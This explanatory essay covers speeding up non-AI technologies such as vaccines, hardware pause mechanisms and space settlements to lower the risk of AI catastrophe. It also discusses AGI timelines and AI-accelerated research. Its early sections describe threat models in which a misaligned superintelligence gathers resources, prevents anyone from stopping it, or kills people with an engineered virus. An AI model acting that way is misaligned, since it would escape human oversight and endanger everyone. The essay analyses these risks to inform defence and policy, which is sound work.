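# Which non-AI technologies would reduce or raise the risk of an AI catastrophe if they were speeded up

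## What does it mean to speed up a technology as protection against AI?

Most efforts to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe focus on how developers train and test it and what the law lets them release. A smaller group of philosophers, scientists and engineers asks whether people could lower the danger from AI by getting some other technology sooner, such as better vaccines, secure software, settlements in space, ways to raise human intelligence, or computer copies of human brains. The general strategy, called differential technology development, is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and to slow the dangerous ones where possible.

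The danger they have in mind comes from misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. A weak misaligned system is mostly a nuisance. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, and even more about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Misaligned systems this capable could lead to an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

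In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), who created the Ethereum blockchain, gives a short version of the usual argument for expecting this. Whatever a superintelligence wants, he argues, it will probably help to get resources and make sure that nobody can stop it. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. The Earth is full of resources and people are the obvious threat, so the argument does not require the machine to hate anyone. Buterin thinks nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting humans that would still work in an unexpected situation. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares the outcome to humans wiping out many species because it was convenient.

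Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that his own figure for a terrible outcome was 8 or 9 percent. These figures are opinions, and Buterin himself warns against trusting speculative stories with many steps. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called a figure near 10 percent almost maximally inconvenient. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the benefits of AI would plainly justify going fast, and if it were one in two, going on as before would be crazy. It is hard to know what to do when the chance is in between, which is part of the appeal of a strategy that involves neither stopping nor rushing.

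### From nanobots to d/acc

The idea is much older than computers. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg suggests that the earliest case may come from China's Warring States era, when followers of Mo Zi developed and spread ways to defend besieged cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The modern version starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2002) argument, in *Existential Risks*, that governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals prevents most of the damage even if some people break it, but a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild may be worthless unless everyone obeys it, since one breach could wipe us out. Bostrom wrote that people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. They should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed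 up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". Vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots should come before many countries can build them.

Bostrom, who is known for warning about AI risk, included superintelligence on his 2002 list of technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could help with the other threats, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would help if it mattered to reach superintelligence by copying human brains. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes the danger from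 nanobots worse. He also wonders whether people simply count a technology as protective if it bears on the danger in the news, which was nanotechnology around 2002 and AI two decades later.

Bostrom returned to the order of arrival in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The case for early superintelligence, as Sandberg sets it out, compares a one-time danger with one that recurs every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's other dangers have a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, meaning a 0.1 percent chance of disaster in a given year if none has happened before, and that a safe superintelligence would end those dangers. A 20-year delay would then add about a 2 percent chance of disaster. If building superintelligence now would carry a 10 percent risk, the delay would lower the total risk only if people used those years to get the risk of building it below about 8 percent. The best order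 therefore depends on how people use the extra time and on the size of these risks, which nobody knows.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, briefly endorsed the strategy in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that speeding up protective technologies relative to a risky one may be feasible even if preventing the risky one is too difficult. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) gave the first full academic account in *Differential technology development*, using low-emission energy as their model of success. They distinguish safety technologies, which modify the dangerous thing itself, from defensive technologies, which reduce the damage without changing it, and substitutes, which deliver similar benefits with less risk. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, illustrates these with coded locks on nuclear weapons, seat belts, and clean energy in place of fossil fuels, respectively. They offered the approach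 as one lens among several, and renamed it in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024).

Buterin brought the idea to a much larger audience in November 2023, during a public quarrel between people who wanted all technology to go faster and people who feared AI. His version, defensive acceleration (d/acc), adds the political condition that the defensive technologies should not concentrate power. He thought too many plans to save the world relied on giving a small group extreme power and hoping for the best. His model is Switzerland, which he argues can manage without a strong central ruler because its mountains make it hard to invade. The technologies he favours include air filters, open-source vaccines, hardened operating systems and cryptographic proofs.

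Few of those were designed with a superintelligence in mind. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wrote that the critics' most compelling objection was about time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't enough time to build all the protective technologies, so people must also slow the dangerous ones. In response, he added legal liability for AI harms to his proposals and, if that proved too weak, a way to pause AI hardware.

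### How a technology could lower the risk, or raise it

A technology other than AI could lower the risk in four ways.

Speeding up a technology could protect against AI by helping people align or delay it. Buterin's pause, for example, would delay AI by requiring industrial AI hardware to contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies all sign a weekly authorisation. Any one of them could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent by withholding its signature. Buterin would want to do that for a year or two at a critical moment.

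Speeding up a protective technology could remove one way for AI to take over. If a misaligned AI planned to kill people with an engineered virus, good air filters and quickly developed vaccines would make that plan less likely to work. How much this helps depends on how many other plans the AI has.

Speeding up a technology could protect against AI by keeping some people alive out of its reach. Nielsen recommends self-sustaining colonies in space, which he expects to be isolated from some, but not all, destructive technologies on Earth. Buterin likes the idea as insurance against other disasters, but writes that "even Mars may not be safe" from a hostile superintelligence.

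Speeding up a technology could also weaken the motive to build AGI. Somebody who wants AGI because it might cure ageing has less reason to hurry if biologists are making progress towards a cure without it. This substitute route looks like the hardest of the four. Sandberg describes the attraction of AI as multiplying human capital indefinitely, and curing even ten diseases would not replace that.

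A technology can do harm in three ways. It can speed up AI, as faster computer chips do. It can also supply a new means of harm. Gene therapists, for example, need viruses that infect people and evade the immune system, and Nielsen observes that whoever learns to control such properties to help people can very often use the same control to harm them. Technologies that can be used both ways are called dual use. Finally, a technology can weaken oversight. Encryption that protects a dissident's messages could also help a company hide a forbidden AI project from inspectors.

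Any proposal to speed up a technology has to pass three tests. The test of effect is whether the technology would work against a misaligned AI, which may look for gaps in the defence, and not just against a careless laboratory or an ordinary criminal. The test of timing is whether it would be ready soon enough. This depends on its lead time, the years between starting work on it and its having a useful effect on AI risk. A thirty-year lead time is not much use if AGI arrives in five years. The test of side effects is what harm speeding it up could cause.

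One can put the three together roughly as

net benefit = (chance it is ready in time × reduction in risk if it is) − risk added by speeding it up.

The last term is outside the brackets because research can make AI more dangerous years before it yields any protection, and even if the protective technology is never finished.

### Can anyone steer technology?

The most common objection is that technologies get built anyway. Bostrom himself stated a version of this, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. In passages from *Superintelligence* reproduced in an online introduction, *Differential technological development*, he answers that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. Sandberg argues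 that vaccines could in principle have come before long sea voyages, and that the Americas would then have escaped massive epidemics. Bostrom also noticed that scientists call it futile to cut research funding but almost never call it futile to increase it.

The historical record supports a modest version of this reply. Sandberg reviewed many attempted bans and found none that was completely effective. In the 1990s the United States failed to contain strong encryption, because code spreads easily. But a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held, and so have bans on human reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone wanted. He concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. The most advanced AI meets the first condition, because it needs enormous data centres, but not the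 other two. Nielsen still thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can be worthwhile, just as people fit locks to their houses even though a determined burglar can get past them.

People have deliberately speeded up technologies before. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but both were superpower contests with superpower budgets. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, cut the price to about 11 percent of its starting level. Funders can pay for that kind of progress, but it took decades, and somebody had to keep paying while solar was still uncompetitive.

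A second objection is that a single defector can undo everyone else's restraint. Sandberg calls the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. If twenty laboratories are considering a project that would be a mistake, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging it and going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Some defectors may go ahead without misjudging the project. Bostrom describes a country that expects others to build a harmful technology anyway, and so decides it may as well take the profits itself. Buterin expects militaries to be the worst case, since governments usually exempt them from the rules.

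But a good protective project can also go ahead with only one willing funder. If twenty funders each independently have an 80 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 99 percent. This gives speeding up a technology an advantage over slowing one down, at least for invention. The advantage is much smaller for deployment, because one philanthropist can fund the design of a better air filter but can't install it in every school.

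The objection that seems to me-too easily waved away in this literature is about prediction.

 

Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no use in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Nielsen adds cases where well-informed people still disagree. Many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's missile shield, though it looked defensive, would tempt the United States to strike first. Some people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others tell him they are obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to control people.

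Sandberg replies that foresight fails often but not always. It works better when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with the energy of a nuclear reaction, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Buterin compares "defence" to "freedom", a word that stays useful even though people disagree about exactly what it covers. That comparison is fair for seat belts but less reassuring for technologies that do not exist yet, which include several of the main candidates here. Nielsen's advice to keep re-evaluating them, with independent judges of varied backgrounds, seems like the minimum.

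Even if funders pick the right technologies, Nielsen doubts that existing markets and institutions would supply enough of them. Markets provide safety well when customers feel harm immediately and can see its cause, a feedback he calls the safety loop. After the fatal crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, and over the last fifty years airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold. The loop works badly when harm is slow, hard to trace or borne by third parties, as with asbestos and carbon dioxide. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who never bought the product, and no company could learn from the first one.

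Closing the loop would take public money, taxes on risk, or rules like the fire code. Nielsen's favourite precedent is fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, through materials, inspection and detection as well as regulation. The threat from fire, however, does not grow more sophisticated each year. Nielsen warns that defences requiring action by the whole of society develop only as fast as institutions can act, while AI may uncover new threats much faster, and he admits that nobody yet has a convincing programme for closing that gap.

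## What is a slow technology worth if powerful AI may come first?

Powerful AI could make work on a slow protective technology pointless in two ways. It could arrive before the technology is ready, and the work would then protect nobody. Or AI could stay under control for a while and do the research itself. If automated scientists can finish in a few months what would take people decades, years of earlier human work may bring the technology forward by only a few weeks.

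How seriously to take either possibility depends on how fast AI is moving.

### The pace of AI in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was as high as 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend held for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

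A computer can check the answers to these tasks. METR also tried some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models by rewarding correct ones. The 27-hour figure may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will replace virologists or space engineers.

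The other important evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and looking at internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

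The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmark scores, and drops to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree. Still, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya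 Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Some of the earliest forecast dates for powerful AI come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of AI taking over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI progress. They define its arrival as roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, would arrive before 2028.

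Others who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures got similar dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation by the end of that year was plausible. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again.)

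At the other end, a reader's comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50 percent chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. That is ninety years later than the AI Futures Project's dates, but much of the gap comes from what the survey asked. Automating every job includes plumbing and childcare, and AI could be extremely dangerous long before it can do those. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher lists two common mistakes that apply here, using the same words for very different events and quoting a single date without its error bars. The survey is also out of date. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a more useful long scenario, in which full automation of AI research takes until about 2045.

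The forecasters' track record gives some reason to keep the error bars wide. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. After that, they underestimated the pace. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, METR's assessment implied, by their reading, that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, an outcome that had a less than 4 percent chance even in their most aggressive model. The group revised its forecasts this much in one autumn and could revise them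 again in either direction.

These forecasts give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI over the nearly fourteen months from 10 November 2026 to the end of 2027, which is a hazard rate of roughly 30 to 60 percent a year. If that rate continued for decades, hardly any technology with a long lead time would look worthwhile, so the main question is whether it would continue.

### The value of arriving ten years sooner

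Advocates of speeding up reprogenetics, the choosing or changing of future children's genes, often hear that AGI will come too soon for it to matter. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027, when a child born today with an exceptional mind would be only about a year old. Advocates agree that in most such futures the work achieves nothing, but they reply that a small chance of arriving in time can still be worth a lot. They use a simple calculation to show how much.

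Call the hazard rate h, and suppose for now that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is 1 − h, so the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. Suppose also that AGI always means catastrophe, and that the technology, once ready, ends the danger for good. A technology that is ready in year 40 then rescues humanity if AGI has not come by year 40, which has probability (1 − h)⁴⁰. If it is ready only in year 50, the probability is (1 − h)⁵⁰. Moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 therefore saves

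(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰,

which is just the chance that AGI comes between those two dates.

| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Saving, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 |
| 20% for ten years, then 2% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1 |

At 5 percent a year, the median arrival time for AGI is less than fourteen years, but it is still worth bringing forward a rescue that is four decades away. At 10 percent a year, the median is under seven years and the saving is still about one percentage point. The saving peaks at about 8 points when h is a little over 2 percent. It shrinks at lower rates because AGI is increasingly likely to come after year 50 anyway, and at higher rates because AGI has probably come before the rescue.

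Two funders might both say "AGI could well come within twenty years" and still have reason to value the ten-year gain very differently. A funder who gives AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving in that time, at a constant yearly rate, should value the gain at about 0.7 of a point. One who gives it a 40 percent chance should value the gain at about 8 points, twelve times as much.

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) gives the general version, in which nobody knows how long the technology will take. Let f(t) be the probability density that a plan takes t years to finish once it has started, and let F(u) be the probability that AGI has caused a catastrophe by year u. Starting the plan in year s₁ and not in a later year s₂ then saves

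∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt.

The term in square brackets is the chance that catastrophe falls between the earlier finishing date and the later one, and the integral averages this chance over all the durations the plan might have. As a rule of thumb, the benefit is the years gained times the yearly chance of catastrophe around the time the plan would finish. A forecast of high risk in 2027 therefore does not by itself determine the value of a technology due in 2060.

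The essay works through a plan to make people more intelligent and have them solve alignment. It assumes the plan has no chance of success for the first twenty years after the method exists, while these people grow up. They must then complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average, so the whole plan takes an average of forty years. With a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, starting in five years rather than ten saves 2.3 percentage points, and starting in ten years rather than twenty saves 3.2. Starting in ten years rather than fifteen saves 1.8 points at that rate and 3.1 points at 3 percent a year.

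Those examples date from August 2022, when the essay could call 5 percent a year pretty aggressive. At 20 percent a year, starting the same plan in five years instead of ten gains less than a hundredth of a point. The constant-rate version of the argument no longer holds on the AI Futures Project's latest numbers.

### Does the rate stay constant?

The yearly chance of AGI probably won't stay at 20 percent. Suppose it is 20 percent in each of the next ten years and 2 percent in each year after that. The chance of getting through the first ten years is only about 11 percent. Moving the rescue from year 50 to year 40 helps only in the worlds that do, because in the others nobody is left to rescue by year 40. In those worlds it cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, which makes the overall saving about 1.1 points. That is ninety times the saving with 20 percent a year throughout.

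The saving is still about 1 percentage point under a far more extreme forecast, with a 50 percent chance in each of three years and 2 percent a year after that.

If companies spent a decade putting money and automated researchers into AI and still did not have AGI, that would be strong evidence that their methods lacked something important, so the rate could fall. It could also fall because the money ran out or governments banned the most dangerous work. But AI research might instead stall for ten years and then take off. If the rate after the first decade were 10 percent a year instead of 2, the saving would shrink to 0.3 of a point. The later rate matters a great deal, but there is almost no evidence about it because it depends on why AGI failed to arrive.

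Being unsure about h has a similar effect even if h is constant. Suppose h is equally likely to be 20 percent or 2 percent. The expected saving is the average of the savings at those two values, which is 4.1 points, nearly all from the possibility that h is 2 percent. Using the average h of 11 percent instead would give a saving of only about 0.65 of a point. Investing in slow technologies is in effect a bet that the short forecasts are wrong. Someone who thinks those forecasts are probably right may still want to make a modest bet, because the stake is the same either way and nearly all the benefit comes if they are wrong.

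Assuming that AGI always leads to catastrophe inflates the numbers much more directly. If the chance is instead 10 percent, which is close to Vitalik Buterin's figure, every saving in the table is a tenth as large. *The benefit of intervening sooner* acknowledges this and says readers should scale its results down.

The estimate should also be lower because the technology may not end the danger. A colony on Mars might survive some AI catastrophes and not others, and highly intelligent people might fail to solve alignment or might use their intelligence to build AGI faster. If the technology removes half the danger, the saving in the case with 20 percent for ten years and 2 percent afterwards is 1.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.05 of a point.

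That is roughly one chance in 1,900 of preventing a catastrophe. Multiplied by the eight billion people alive today, it comes to about four million lives. But getting that benefit requires bringing a whole technology forward by ten years, which might take billions of dollars and most of a scientific field. A donor who brings it forward by a month gets less than a hundredth as much. The hazard-rate argument shows only that the benefit isn't zero. Whether the money would be better spent on alignment research or AI regulation depends on costs, which the argument doesn't cover.

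The model also wrongly treats AI and the technology as independent. A technology that gives people another way to get what they want from AGI might slow AGI down, and one that needs faster computers would speed it up. More importantly, if AGI is close because AI is speeding up research, AI may speed up the protective technology too.

### If governments slow AI down

All of the calculations above leave the date of AGI to chance. Several groups want governments to choose it.

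The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends, but does not predict, that the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree to a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret, and are open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say the extra decade is meant to give people time to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and avoid concentrating too much power. By November the same forecasters expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027, so a delay to 2040 now looks more valuable and harder to get.

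Slowing AI development by about a decade would most help technologies that take a moderate time to develop. If work on a technology that needs twelve years starts in 2027, it will be ready in 2039, which is nine years too late if superintelligence comes in 2030 but a year early if it comes in 2040. A technology that needs two years would be worth having even without the slowdown, and one that needs thirty would be late in both cases unless the slowdown lasted much longer.

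*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a pause that might last long enough for a slow technology to matter. Its draft treaty would hold off superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. The pause would have no set end date, and someone would still have to make safe development possible.

Advocates of slow technologies stress that a pause in AI only helps permanently if people achieve something during it. If they spend ten years negotiating extensions and then the agreement collapses, they face the same danger with the same knowledge, possibly with faster computers. *AI 2040* proposes using the pause mainly for alignment research. That is the obvious choice if ten more years can solve alignment. If alignment is much harder than that, the pause needs a second purpose, such as raising human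 intelligence or building defences that work even when alignment fails.

If a technology would end the danger, delaying AGI by a year does as much to get it ready in time as finishing it a year earlier, provided that work on it continues during the delay. Either way, the technology arrives before AGI if it would otherwise have been less than a year late. People who campaign for a pause and people who fund slow technologies are therefore both working to close the gap between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of the technology. But a pause gives everyone alive another year even if it achieves nothing else, whereas they gain nothing from a technology that arrives a year earlier but still too late.

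The obvious drawback of delaying AI is that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers continue in the meantime, as Bostrom argues in his case for early superintelligence. If these dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, waiting from 2027 to 2040 adds about 1.3 percentage points of risk. If the chance is 0.5 percent, waiting adds about 6.3 points, and the delay would have to make AI much safer to be worth it. Critics of a slowdown also point out that about 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and that slower growth would leave more people poor. The treaty proposal itself acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

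These are serious drawbacks, but the risk from other dangers can change too. Better defences against pandemics would lower it, and so make waiting safer. A technology like that has value in a slowdown even if it does nothing against a misaligned AI.

### If AI does the research

Suppose now that AI arrives, doesn't immediately take over, and can do science. Would that make today's research a waste of money?

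If AI later speeds up research, much of the time gained by funding a slow technology now will be lost. Suppose a technology needs twenty years of desk research at today's pace, and two years from now AI begins to do this research ten times as fast. After two years of human work, eighteen years' worth remains, which takes AI 1.8 years, so the technology is ready after 3.8 years. If funders pay for an extra year's worth of research within the first two years, AI has seventeen years' worth left and the technology is ready after 3.7 years. The extra year of human work brings the technology forward by about five weeks.

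Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts this conclusion. It expects some current work to be obsolete soon, and recommends leaving tasks that AI could do easily later and spending the time on something else.

The result is different if the technology also needs a factory that takes five years to build. If construction starts today, the factory is ready in year 5, long after the research is finished. If construction starts two years from now, the factory is ready in year 7. Starting two years earlier therefore makes the technology available two full years sooner, however clever the AI is.

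AI research itself shows how much slow steps can limit progress. Cotra estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall pace of progress. Some of that progress comes from computing power rather than better algorithms, so algorithms would have to be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. In a simple economic model where the two count equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. On this estimate, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the overall pace, even though most experiments in the field run on a computer.

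If a biology laboratory followed the same simple model and its experiments ran no faster, researchers who thought ten times as fast would make progress about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). This estimate is too high when a step takes a fixed time, such as watching a material age for ten years or following a child to the age of twenty. AI may make some of these waits unnecessary, for example by simulating an experiment well enough to replace it, and better robots could speed up construction. But people would need physical tests to check the simulation before they could trust it.

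This suggests a rough rule that money spent now should go to steps that take a long time for physical or political reasons and do not depend on discoveries that AI has yet to make. Stockpiles are the clearest case, because a mask in a warehouse will still work even if AI invents a better one. Factories qualify if they can switch between products, but a plant designed around today's vaccine may be useless for one that AI designs in 2029. Permissions qualify because regulators, parliaments and ethics committees will not work ten times as fast just because scientists do. Funders could get a trial design or a type of building approved before anyone needs it.

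Long-term data may be the most worthwhile thing to fund. It takes twenty years to measure how people's health changes over twenty years, and an AI that arrives in 2030 can analyse old measurements but can't go back and take missing ones. The same is true of long physical tests, such as whether a sealed habitat still recycles its air after ten years.

Forethought gives similar advice for AI applications, such as tools that forecast new dangers, help rivals negotiate, verify treaties or watch for pandemic viruses. It proposes collecting specialised data, including the working notes that scientists normally throw away, devising tests of how well the tools work, and preparing institutions to adopt them quickly. It doubts that anyone could bring such an application forward by decades, because companies will build most of the useful ones anyway, and considers months or occasionally years more realistic.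 But when AI is advancing fast, a few months could decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against. Forethought thinks about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this work. It also warns that some of the tools could do harm, for instance by helping a small group seize power.

It also recommends getting the people who control computing power to promise some of it to protective research, which applies to every technology in the rest of this subject. The argument that AI will do the work later assumes that somebody will ask it to. A company in a race may have a million automated researchers and set all of them to making better AI, leaving none for air filters or secure software.

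There may be little or no time between AI becoming good enough to do the research and becoming good enough to take over. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some challenges will arrive before an aligned superintelligence that could help with them. Cotra's naive extrapolation of the current acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. If that is right, AI might design a vaccine factory in an afternoon, but people would have only a few months to build it. If that AI were misaligned, they would have to spend some of those months checking its work.

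## Would people in space survive a misaligned AI?

A self-sufficient settlement on another world would take longer to build than most other proposed protections. The idea is attractive because people living there might survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, even if nobody had predicted it.

Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has long made this argument, and the company now makes it to investors. SpaceX wrote in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes another passage that calls reliance on one planet "a single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose failure brings down the whole system.

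*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, puts the risk of human extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at about one in a million a year or less. At that rate, the risk would take ten thousand years to add up to 1 percent. The average mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans are unusually numerous, widespread and adaptable. The author worries much more about dangers that people create, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the value of settling another planet depends mainly on how well it protects against those.

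### How soon could a settlement live without Earth?

Musk keeps changing his dates for settling the Moon and Mars. In February 2026 he shifted SpaceX's focus from Mars to the Moon because the Moon would be quicker. According to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026), he thought a city on the Moon might take less than ten years and a city on Mars more than twenty. TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* reports that in July he aimed to send the first cargo to both by the end of the year, people to Mars within five years, and enough people to the Moon for a self-sufficient city within ten. Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026) reports that he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base in that decade, and admitted that this was an outrageous number when only a dozen or so have ever been there.

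Kommersant reports that by early December, Musk expected Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, to land on the Moon in late 2028. He hoped it would make an uncrewed landing on Mars in five to six years. Five months earlier, he had given the same date for landing people there.

Even that date is uncertain. Starship has reached orbit, but it "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can complete Moon or Mars missions (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*). Nobody can yet take anyone to Mars (CTV News, *A look at the SpaceX IPO by the numbers*). The trip takes six to nine months, according to DW, and the planets line up well for it only about every 26 months. If an empty Starship lands in late 2031, people could follow from 2033, which leaves about four chances to send settlers before 2040.

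To live without Earth, those settlers would then have to learn to make their own air, food, medicines, spare parts and eventually computer chips. Otherwise they would die once a vital component wore out and they couldn't replace it. The usual figure for a self-sufficient city is a million people. *We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs* (Condon, 2026) reports that Musk will receive part of his pay only if Mars has a permanent colony that large and SpaceX reaches a stock market value of $7.5 trillion. That is a condition for a bonus, not an estimate of how many people self-sufficiency requires. Fewer people might be enough if robots did most of the work, though robots that capable would bring back the risk of misaligned AI that the settlers were trying to escape.

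For a rough estimate of the cost, suppose each of a million settlers needs ten tonnes of equipment and supplies, or 10 million tonnes in all. That is probably too little for a sealed home and a share of every factory. By March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. It designed the current Starship to carry 100 tonnes to Earth orbit, so the cargo would need 100,000 flights, plus more to refuel ships for the journey to Mars. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. At $185 per kilogram, just getting the cargo to Earth orbit would cost about $1.9 trillion. At the first Falcon 9's $2,700 per kilogram, it would cost $27 trillion.

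Antarctica is another reason to expect slow progress. It has air, water and normal gravity, and ships can reach it in days. But a commenter on the Practical Ethics post notes that no colony there supports itself economically, let alone survives without outside supplies.

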